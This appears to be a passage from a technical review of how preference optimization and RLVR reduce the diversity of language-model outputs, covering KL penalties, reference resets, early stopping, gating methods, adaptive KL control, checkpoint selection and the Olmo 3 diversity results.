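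Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) encountered this problem in a much longer run. In *Scaling Up RL*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight stages, using GRPO with β = 0.0001. They found that as the policy moved away from the reference, the KL term could come to dominate the loss and limit further learning. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a copy of the current policy and reset the optimizer state. In one case, performance on programming problems had dropped sharply, and training recovered after the reset.

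The results in *Scaling Up RL* support using resets to keep a long run improving, but they do not isolate the effect of resetting the reference model. Clearing the optimizer may have helped by itself, and several stages also brought new data, a changed reward or more samples per prompt. In a separate test, entropy fell more slowly with the small KL penalty than with no penalty. The paper does not report whether answers to the same problem became more alike after each reset.

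### Continuing or starting over

Developers can avoid compounding by restarting both the policy and the reference from the supervised model each round and training on new data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares this with continuing from the last policy. The experiments used four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps on a 410-million-parameter model, with a larger reward model in place of human raters.

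Policies carried over from the previous round started each round far from the supervised model. They exploited the reward model's errors in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the entropy lost over the long optimization. Restarting the policy each round and training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. Each round improved the gold reward by less than the one before, and progress had nearly stopped after three rounds.

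Starting each round from a point partway between the previous round's starting policy and its final policy worked better than starting from the final policy, but it could not recover the most over-optimized runs. Wolf and colleagues measured reward, not the variety of answers. The formula for the optimum suggests that restarting each round from the original model should also keep losses of variety from adding up across rounds, because only the latest reward model would matter.

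In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a slight personality trait, such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated rounds of DPO. Each round treated the previous round's model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When training continued from the previous round's model, the trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait grew in only one setting, and it stopped growing there after the second round.

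The optimal policies for continuing and restarting are too similar to explain this difference. Pairs built this way imply a reward of ln(π_last/π₀), so an optimal round at β = 0.1 would multiply the shift in log-odds by 11 when continuing from π_last and by 10 when restarting from π₀. The restarted runs must have stopped far short of their optimum, and how far a policy could move in one round limited how much the trait shifted.

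Roe and colleagues found that the next-token branching factor, a measure of variety in word choice, initially rose along with the trait. It fell in the runs where the text lost coherence. A model can thus take on the same personality in nearly every answer while its next word becomes harder to predict.

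## Early stopping and other ways to limit the loss

Stopping a run early preserves whatever diversity the model still has at that point. In theory this has the same effect as a KL penalty, but the two have differed in real runs. To choose when to stop, a developer has to measure both diversity and quality.

### Why stopping can replace a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the idealized run reaches the optimal policy for penalty strength β when the step size times the number of steps, ηt, equals 1/β. For example, stopping at ηt = 5 gives the same policy as training to convergence with β = 0.2.

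Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version of this for sequences of decisions, such as the choice of each token in an answer. They study natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, not by how much its parameters change. If R(π) is the average reward and π₀ the starting policy, the policy at time t is the one that maximizes

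R(π) − (1/t) · D(π, π₀)

D(π, π₀) is the sum of the KL divergences between the next choices of π and the starting policy π₀ along the paths that π takes, with later choices discounted. At time t, the reward is below its maximum by at most D(π\*, π₀)/t, where π\* is the policy closest to π₀ among those with the highest reward. If D(π\*, π₀) is 10 nats, the shortfall at t = 100 is at most 0.1 points.

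A developer can also use a penalty and stop before convergence. In the idealized run, the strength of the tilt towards high rewards is then

s = ( 1 − exp(−βηt) ) / β

With β = 0.1 and ηt = 10, s is 6.3. An unpenalized run reaches the same s at ηt = 6.3. The penalty and the stopping time move the policy along the same path, so both give the same variety at the same reward.

Real training follows this path only loosely. The theorem assumes that the policy can adjust each choice in each situation separately, which a neural network cannot do. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that PPO takes approximately natural gradient steps if it penalizes KL from the previous policy, but most RLHF uses a version that clips the updates instead. Under plain gradient ascent, common answers gain probability faster than equally good rare ones, which changes the path. A KL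 penalty also keeps pulling the policy back after it drifts by chance, whereas early stopping only gives it less time to drift.

### Gold reward under different penalties

The best-known test of the equivalence is by Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance. In their PPO runs, which used a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each, a stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier.

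They warned that this may depend on hyperparameters. A team member later said that it had not appeared with some other settings, but had appeared again in other environments.

At the same KL distance, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones, but no higher gold reward. Identical policies would have had identical proxy rewards, so the runs must have produced different policies with about the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues saw this wider gap between proxy and gold reward as a reason to use no penalty in their other experiments. The team member guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given distance, and that those steps exploit the proxy in some additional way.

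If the proxy were nearly as accurate as the gold model, a higher proxy reward at the same distance should also mean a higher gold reward. The equivalence may therefore weaken as reward models improve.

Gao and colleagues' result supports stopping early to protect quality, but it gives no reason to expect either early stopping or a KL penalty to preserve more diversity than the other. The penalized and unpenalized policies had different proxy scores, so they were not the same policy, and their diversity may differ. Two policies at the same KL distance can have very different entropies, even with equal gold reward. Settling the question would require stopping an unpenalized run at the KL distance where a penalized one levelled off, then sampling several answers per prompt from each and comparing their diversity.

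One RLVR study suggests that a KL penalty can slow entropy loss without ending training early, so accuracy can keep improving. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to write database queries. Without a KL penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. The benefit of sampling more answers was largest at the earliest checkpoints. With a small penalty that decayed during training, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving well past the point where the unpenalized run levelled off. Stopping the unpenalized run at step 40 would have preserved little entropy and missed the gains that the penalized run made later.

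### Training on problems the model can already solve

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the clearest case for shorter runs in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows the model's scores averaged across two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath.

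| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs raised pass@1 by almost 11 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.5. The remaining fifteen lowered pass@256 by another 4.6 points and raised pass@1 by only 0.4. Over those fifteen epochs, success on the training problems still rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on a validation set stayed at around 72%.

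Epochs are an uneven measure of training here because the learning rate followed a cosine decay. If it fell to zero with no warm-up, the first five epochs accounted for nearly half of the learning rate summed over the run. Smaller updates may therefore explain some of the plateau in pass@1, though they were still large enough to lower pass@256.

Chen and colleagues explain the result through the formula for pass@k. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

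pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1). If p is 1/8, pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%, so making the model more reliable on that problem adds nothing. Each update can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most, and because the network shares its parameters, this can cost it solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues call such updates overtraining. By the end of the run, the model solved 64.3% of the training problems on at least seven of its eight attempts, up from 16.0% early on.

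They go further and argue that one success in eight attempts is enough to treat a problem as solved for pass@256. That is usually right, but eight attempts give only a rough estimate of p. A problem with p = 1% has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%, so it still has some room to improve.

To test this account, they trained versions of the model that updated only on problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts. Updating only on problems where all eight attempts failed raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both benchmarks, and updating on problems with more successes could produce progressively larger declines. This fits their explanation, but the number of successes also affects the direction of the updates, which can only make wrong answers less probable when every attempt fails and can only reinforce correct ones when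 every attempt succeeds. Giving less weight to correct answers protects pass@256 by itself, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the choice of problems and how much from the direction of the updates.

Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), in effect stops training on each problem separately. Starting from the assumption that every value of p is equally likely, it uses the m successes in n attempts to work out which values remain plausible. It then gives the problem the weight

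u(m) = E[ k(1 − p)^(k−1) ]

where the average is over those plausible values. With n = 8 and k = 16, the values they used, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6.0. The weight falls to 2.1 after one success, 0.66 after two and 0.19 after three. With four or more, it is below the cutoff and the method skips the update. Since success rates change, a problem can return to training later if the model starts to fail on it.

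The next table compares gating with early stopping. All the trained models were trained with a loss that gives correct answers 0.3 times the usual weight, so the full run does less damage than the one above.

| | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
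| Stopped at 10 epochs | 37.3% | 74.9% | 37.6% | 78.3% |
| Stopped at 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Stopping at five epochs recovered about three quarters of the lost pass@256 on OlympiadBench and half on MinervaMath. However, it lowered pass@1 by 2 to 3 points, whereas early stopping had almost no downside in the first run. Gating beat the five-epoch model on all four scores, although its pass@1 was still 1.4 to 1.8 points below the full run's. Gating reduces the number of updates but not the amount of sampling, because the model has to attempt a problem before it can be skipped.

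Chen and colleagues used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. Preference optimization has no direct counterpart to a solved problem, since a reward model can nearly always score one acceptable answer slightly above another. The nearest equivalent would be a prompt on which further training no longer improves human ratings, and finding those prompts would require new human ratings during the run.

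### Holding KL distance at a target

Instead of fixing β, a developer can fix the distance and let β vary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances, which made them hard to compare. Their controller measures the relative error and adjusts β accordingly:

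e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the KL target is 8 nats, the policy is at 10 nats and β is 0.05. The relative error is 0.25, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.051. If the policy is at 9 nats instead, the error is 0.125 and β rises to 0.0506. If the policy is below 8 nats, β falls and training can move the policy farther from the reference model.

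Since β can rise by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. That is a small fraction of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, which had roughly 2,000 to 4,000 batches. In a run of 50 updates, β could grow at most 2.7-fold, which may be too slow to stop an early collapse. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* lets developers choose the starting coefficient, the target and a "horizon" that sets how strongly β responds.

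A slow controller can also overshoot. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with adaptive control started at β = 0.05, and its reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term dominated the reward.

A policy can lose diversity while its KL stays constant, because KL is cross-entropy minus entropy, and the two can fall together. For example, a policy at the 8-nat target might have a cross-entropy of 60 nats and an entropy of 52. If it then concentrates on answers to which the reference model assigns higher probability, these could drop to 40 and 32. The policy would have lost 20 nats of entropy, but the controller would not change β because KL would still be 8 nats.

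### KL budgets

A KL budget is an upper limit on how far the policy may move from the original model, not a target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched for a starting β and discarded any run that ended more than 20 nats from the original model, because larger distances had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. A developer can also stop training when the policy reaches this limit. The right limit depends on the algorithm and answer length, so a budget from one recipe may not suit another.

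Some methods limit how unevenly each update weights its samples. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) gives samples with higher rewards more weight, and strengthens this weighting only until the weights are a fixed KL distance γ from uniform. For N samples, the effective number that contribute to the update is then N · exp(−γ). With 16 samples and γ = 0.69, this is about 8 however much the best sample's reward exceeds the others, which prevents one lucky sample from dominating the update.

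However, small updates add up. Ten updates of 0.01 nats each would move the policy about 1 nat if they all push in the same direction. A budget for each update limits how fast the policy moves, but how far it can go still depends on the number of updates.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The most direct way to limit diversity loss is to save checkpoints during training, measure the quality and diversity of each, and choose the highest-quality one that stays above a minimum diversity. The table shows an invented example. Win rate is measured against the starting model, embedding distance is averaged over 16 answers per prompt, and the last column gives the share of prompts on which all 16 answers make the same main point.

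| Step | Win rate | Embedding distance | Prompts with one kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.45 | 2% |
| 100 | 58% | 0.42 | 4% |
| 200 | 63% | 0.37 | 9% |
| 300 | 65% | 0.31 | 22% |
| 400 | 66% | 0.24 | 41% |
| 500 | 66% | 0.20 | 55% |

Suppose the developer wants to keep at least 80% of the starting embedding distance, or 0.36. The checkpoints at steps 0, 100 and 200 meet this minimum, and step 200 has the highest win rate of the three. Continuing to step 300 would add 2 points of win rate, but if the win rates come from 500 comparisons each, the standard error is also about 2 points. The evidence that variety falls between steps 200 and 300 is much clearer than the evidence that quality improves.

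Choosing a checkpoint by win rate alone would lead to step 400 or 500, while choosing by embedding distance alone would lead to the untrained model. Multiplying the two scores gives the best result at step 100. A rule that no more than 5% of prompts may have a single kind of answer also leads to step 100, and it is useful because an average can hide prompts that have already collapsed. The minimum acceptable diversity depends on what the model is for. A summarizer may need very little variety, but a tool for generating story ideas may need more than the 0.37 that remains at step 200.

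A fair comparison uses the same prompts, number of samples and sampling temperature at every checkpoint. The quality score should come from people or from a judge not used in training, because the proxy reward can keep rising while real quality falls.

In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026), choosing image classifiers only by how well their confidence matched their accuracy picked the untrained model in about 95% of runs on one dataset. Those models classified only about 2% of test images correctly. Choosing a checkpoint for maximum diversity, with no requirement for quality, risks the same mistake.

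*Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) compares rules for choosing a checkpoint of an image generator. Selecting for realism alone gave epoch 90, selecting for diversity alone gave epoch 250, and selecting for both gave epoch 315. The best compromise may not lie between the checkpoints that are best on each measure alone, so it makes sense to score checkpoints from the whole run.

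A rule that ranks finished checkpoints well may be a poor rule for deciding when to end a run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When they finished every planned epoch and then chose a checkpoint, selecting by the target measure, such as accuracy, often worked as well as or better than selecting by a validation loss. When they instead stopped once the target measure had failed to improve for a set number of epochs, selecting by that measure could do worse. A plausible reason is that a few flat readings end the run before later improvements appear. Diversity scores from small samples are also noisy, so finishing the run and choosing afterwards is safer if the compute is available.

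Checkpoint selection matters even more when training has several stages. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), each stage keeps the checkpoint that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one on the largest share of validation pairs. That checkpoint becomes the starting policy and the reference for the next stage. The selection rule doesn't measure diversity, so if it selects a narrow model, later KL penalties will keep the policy close to that model.

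### Rolling back after an entropy collapse

A developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training with different settings. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and inspects images. Another model scored the agent's final answers against known correct ones, so the study is closer to RLVR than to preference optimization.

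Their trigger compares moving averages of token entropy, H, and of the answer score, a, with their values w updates earlier:

H(earlier) − H(now) ≥ δ_H  and  |a(now) − a(earlier)| ≤ δ_a

Both conditions must hold for several checks in a row. A fall in entropy is acceptable while scores are still improving, because the model may be becoming more confident in good actions. When entropy falls and the score stays flat, the rule restores the policy and optimizer from the last checkpoint before the collapse. Training then resumes with the entropy bonus coefficient raised to 0.005 and the learning rate lowered from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

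Tai and colleagues resumed from step 20 and compared the new continuation with the original one. In the new continuation, entropy eventually recovered, KL distance grew more slowly and validation scores were higher. Generating the attempts for each step took 25 minutes on average in the later part of the run, so continuing with a collapsed policy would have used a lot of compute. However, the comparison covers only about five steps. It also doesn't show which of the two settings helped, because both changed at once.

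The trigger would need to change for preference optimization, where the proxy reward often keeps rising while variety falls, so the second condition might never hold. A better version would replace the training score with ratings from an independent judge, and token entropy with a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

### What recent training recipes do

Published recipes have moved away from penalties on distance from a reference model, at least for agents and reasoning. Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Adaptive control of the penalty has also become less common. TRL's developers removed the controller when they rewrote the training library, and open-instruct,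 the Allen Institute for AI's training code, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

*Tmax* (2026), from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, describes an open recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. According to Lambert, who worked on it, a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. A KL penalty creates the same trade-off in preference optimization.

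Many of these recipes now limit how far the policy drifts from the slightly older version that generated its samples. The limit is meant to keep training stable, since the two versions can diverge during long tasks. Like a budget for each update, it slows the policy's drift from the original model but doesn't keep the policy near that model, so it does little to protect diversity over a long run.

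Lambert argues that penalties matter less in RLVR because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. That is a good argument about reward, but diversity can still fall. Chen and colleagues' model lost over 9 points of pass@256 when trained with a checker and no penalty. The argument also doesn't apply to preference optimization, which still usually relies on a learned reward. The lecture covers KL, stability and forgetting, but mentions no recipe that selects checkpoints by the diversity of their answers.

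### When stopping is not enough

Early stopping can only select a policy the run produces along the way. If variety disappears in the first 50 steps, as token entropy did in Xu and colleagues' RLVR runs, and quality keeps improving for hundreds more, no checkpoint will have both high variety and the best quality. The developer then has to change the training, for example with a stronger penalty at the start, a curiosity bonus or a different choice of preference pairs. In the few preference optimization runs that have been tracked, the loss seems more gradual, which would make stopping more useful there.

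A stopping rule also fails if it monitors the wrong kind of variety. A rule based on token entropy would have ranked GRPO as the safest of the seven methods that Zou and colleagues compared, although four of the others kept a wider variety of ideas. Pass@k can also miss a loss of variety on easy problems. In Chen and colleagues' study, the starting model already solved 96% of the MATH-500 benchmark problems within 256 attempts, and a model could keep that score while losing most of its alternative solutions.

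The starting model's answers may already lack variety. If their embedding distance is 0.20, a floor at 80% of the starting value lets it fall to 0.16, and the answers are very similar even if training stops at step 0. An absolute floor, or a comparison with the model from before supervised fine-tuning, would reveal the problem but not fix it. Restoring variety requires training that favours rare good answers, as DivPO does.

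## Why the same training dose costs some models more diversity

Two models can lose very different amounts of diversity in preference optimization even with the same β. The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and measured semantic diversity mainly by embedding distance.

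### Two lines from one base model

Olmo 3's Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while its Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The table shows how much each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's. The scores cover only the final answers.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
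|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO removed almost six times as much diversity from the Instruct line as from the Think line. The Instruct line had more diversity left before DPO, but it also lost a larger share of it, 37% compared with 11% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the supervised data. Think's examples came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's supervised training started from Think's supervised checkpoint and raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. The breadth of the data may explain this recovery, but the amount of training also differed. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, lists 45.4 billion tokens of supervised training for Think and 3.4 billion for Instruct.

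### Equal β and unequal doses

The DPO stages for Instruct and Think both used a β of 5, one epoch and batches of 128 pairs. (Olmo 3's loss divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, so this β isn't comparable with the usual 0.1. For 500-token answers, it acts like an ordinary β of 0.01.) But according to *Olmo 3*, Instruct trained on 260,000 pairs and Think on 150,000, and Instruct's learning rate was 12.5 times as high. Summed over all steps, Instruct's learning rate was about 22 times Think's.

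Instruct's greater loss of diversity could therefore come from a larger training dose or a more varied starting point. The scores for individual tasks help distinguish between these explanations. Each cell shows the embedding distance before and after DPO.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.109, 0.081 | 0.112, 0.095 |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.191, 0.165 | 0.172, 0.154 |
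| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.141, 0.118 | 0.170, 0.120 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.090, 0.064 | 0.282, 0.083 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 0.095, 0.076 | 0.218, 0.068 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.119, 0.074 | 0.327, 0.158 |

On HumanEval and IFEval, the Think and Instruct lines had similar diversity before DPO and lost similar amounts, despite the difference in dose. Most of the gap in diversity loss comes from tasks like XSum, where Instruct started with two or three times as much diversity as Think. This suggests that starting diversity mattered more than dose. The larger dose may still have contributed, since Instruct lost twice as much as Think on Alpaca after starting only slightly higher.

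A simple explanation for why DPO did little to reduce Think's diversity is that Think had few alternative answers left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues instead suggest that the gradient was small because the preferred and rejected answers are almost equally typical of a narrowed model's output. That is doubtful, since most of the pairs contrast a strong Qwen model with a very weak one, and DPO's gradient with respect to the margin starts at the same size for every pair, whatever the policy.

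### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Six more models, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity on average, with task averages from 71% to 105%. These runs had no KL penalty, which the developers removed from all their reinforcement learning to allow larger changes to the policy. *Olmo 3* reports that removing it did not cause over-optimization or instability.

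A KL penalty is not always necessary to preserve diversity. The number of training steps was also a poor predictor of diversity loss. *Olmo 3* lists 1,400 steps for Think's RLVR stage, which gained some diversity, and only 450 for Instruct's, which lost diversity.

However, the 93% partly reflects how little the RL-Zero models changed on many tasks, which gave them little opportunity to lose diversity there. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

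The RL-Zero model for general chat, which trained on scores from an AI judge, is the closest of the six to preference optimization. It beat the base model in 77% of comparisons on Alpaca, but its embedding distance there fell by about half, from 0.319 to 0.155. The judge's scores may not have caused this loss of diversity, because two models that trained on other rewards lost almost as much on the same task.

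Karouzos and colleagues also report that the type of reward predicted how much diversity a model lost. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while the original code model kept 88%. But this gap depends heavily on CRUXEval, where the instruction-following model's diversity doubled. Without that task, the two models kept 93% and 89%.

They recommend reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to restore some of the diversity lost during DPO. Their experiment can't support that advice because it includes no run with a penalty for comparison. Chen and colleagues' overtraining runs also show that leaving out the penalty is not always safe.

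### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

A model's answers can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes, which is usually welcome, or because it gives fewer kinds of good answer. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If the distance falls equally in both sets, the model is giving fewer kinds of good answer, but if it falls only in the full set, the lost variety was in the errors.

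They estimate that genuine narrowing accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval but less than 10% on HumanEval. The finished Instruct model's scores show the same contrast.

| | All answers: base, Instruct | Correct answers: base, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349, 0.154 | 0.333, 0.155 |
| HumanEval | 0.411, 0.093 | 0.123, 0.091 |

An IFEval answer that breaks a rule, such as a word limit, can still contain a good idea, so removing rule-breaking answers may not reduce the range of ideas much. On HumanEval, however, most of the base model's variety came from programs that failed.

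The HumanEval estimate is less reliable because few of the base model's programs were correct, either 1.6% or 18% depending on which of the study's tables one uses. The score for correct programs covers only problems with at least two correct programs. For the base model, these were probably the easier problems, where solutions may be more alike. If so, the estimate understates how much diversity fell among correct programs.

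A model can also look more varied only because its answers have become worse. Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering and concluded that this did not restore diversity. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, however, embedding distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The share of summaries that beat the reference fell from 98% to 50%, so much of the added variety may have come from poor summaries.

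*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) accounts for accuracy differently. It follows a Qwen3-8B model through supervised training on games and compares each checkpoint's diversity with the highest possible at that accuracy. In most cases, diversity fell much faster than accuracy rose during the first few epochs, so fewer mistakes could not explain the whole loss.

Counting only good answers can reverse which model looks more diverse. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked Llama models to write any program that could process a given kind of input. One of their measures divides the number of different behaviours among working programs by the number of attempts. If 4 of a base model's 16 programs work and all 4 behave differently, it scores 4/16. If a preference-tuned model writes 14 working programs out of 16, with 6 different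 behaviours, it scores 6/16, although its working programs are more alike.

In practice, preference-tuned models often had lower diversity on ordinary measures but produced more variety among acceptable outputs, because more of their outputs were acceptable. A second version of the measure, based on pairs of programs, is flawed because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model would score about 0.5 if half its programs failed and the rest all did the same thing.

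### Wording and meaning on story prompts

The Think models' stories became more varied in wording and less varied in meaning, and the scores after each stage show when this happened.

| | Wording (EAD) | Meaning (embedding distance) | NLI diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.23 | 0.540 | 1.16 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.240 | 1.13 |
| After DPO | 0.83 | 0.205 | 1.18 |
| After RLVR | 0.80 | 0.199 | 1.12 |

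DPO made the stories more varied according to EAD and NLI, but less varied according to embedding distance. A plot of diversity against the amount of DPO could therefore rise or fall for the same stories, depending on the metric.

Part of the early rise in EAD may reflect less repetition within each story. Base models often repeat themselves in long texts, especially at low temperatures, and EAD counts a phrase repeated within one story the same as a phrase shared by two stories. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at its recommended settings, including a temperature of 1, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while embedding distance rose only from 0.54 to 0.59.

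The effect on wording also depends on the task. Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning was associated with less varied wording in code but more in creative writing.

### Longer supervised training before reinforcement learning

A model can lose much of its variety before reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested this by varying only the length of supervised training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs, then gave each checkpoint the same 400 steps of GRPO. The table shows averages over three seeds.

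| Supervised epochs | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have picked the one that did worst in reinforcement learning. In a more thorough test after training, with 128 samples per problem, the gap was smaller and a different checkpoint scored highest. Pass@10 was 64.3% for the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, 59.7% for the 1.0-epoch one and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch one. All five checkpoints had scored higher on this test before GRPO.

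Aphale and Liu trace the failure to groups of eight attempts that all succeed or all fail, which give GRPO no signal. With a success rate of p, the chance of such a group is

(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸

For the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, it was 19% at the start. By step 200 of one run, the success rate had fallen to 2%, and 85% of groups provided no signal. The lack of signal explains why the model struggled to recover, but not why its success rate fell, because the model began with the highest success rate of the five.

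They attribute the initial fall to low entropy, but the evidence is limited because they measured entropy only at the first token of each answer. When they raised entropy artificially by changing the targets in supervised training, the best pass@10 fell to 21.4%. Extra entropy helps only if it spreads probability over plausible answers.

A KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the best pass@10 from 52.7% to 46.1% for the 5.8-epoch checkpoint and from 82.4% to 68.4% for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint. This result comes from a single seed with an untuned β, but it fits d'Aliberti and colleagues' RLVR sweep, where the penalty worked best on problems for which the starting model already had varied solutions.

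*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly argues that entropy bonuses often bring little benefit during reinforcement learning because supervised training has already made the model too predictable.

Longer supervised training does not always cause this damage. When Aphale and Liu repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but the best pass@10 stayed between 86% and 89%. That model solved at least 35% of problems per attempt before GRPO, so few groups lacked a training signal. This failure should be less common in preference optimization, because a reward model rarely gives eight different answers exactly the same score.

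### Designing a fair dose-response experiment

Experiments that isolate the effect of β or training length should start every run from the same weights, because two checkpoints with matching scores can still respond differently to the same training. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares two 4-billion-parameter agents that had different supervised training but began reinforcement learning with similar reward and entropy. Under the same GRPO procedure, one agent's entropy kept rising late in training, while the other's fell and only partly recovered.

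The runs should also use the same prompts and, in DPO, the same preference pairs. In methods that sample new answers during training, the answers will differ between runs, but the rule for scoring them can stay fixed. The reward model and the scale of its scores must also stay the same, since the strength of a given β depends on that scale.

Sampling settings also affect measured diversity, so the temperature and the rule for discarding improbable tokens should both stay fixed. Changing both from the base Olmo model's recommended settings to the study's lowered embedding distance by 11% on average, almost three times the loss from DPO in the Think line.

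Answer length is harder to control because training often changes it. Karouzos and colleagues argue that length does not explain their results. For example, answers to GSM8K and TruthfulQA both average about 140 words, but their embedding distances are 0.128 and 0.262. These averages combine all 13 models, so they cannot show whether learning to write longer answers to the same prompts makes a model appear more varied. A researcher could check by cutting answers to a common length or comparing only sets of similar length.

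Models compared for diversity should also be equal in quality. In one such comparison from the Olmo study, the Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero mathematics model were both right about 49% of the time on algebra problems, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied.

A stronger KL penalty (a larger β) usually slows improvement, so an experiment that varies β can't hold both quality and training length fixed. Researchers can save checkpoints throughout each run, record their KL distance, and plot diversity against quality for each β. If the curves coincide, a larger β only slows training, and stopping a run with a smaller β earlier would preserve just as much diversity. If the curve for a larger β is higher, the penalty preserves diversity that early stopping would lose. Running several seeds per setting would show whether a gap between the curves is larger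 than expected by chance.

The same approach could show how much of Olmo 3 Instruct's 23-point loss came from its starting point and how much from its larger dose. This would take four runs, applying both DPO recipes to both supervised checkpoints, and the developers have already done two of them.
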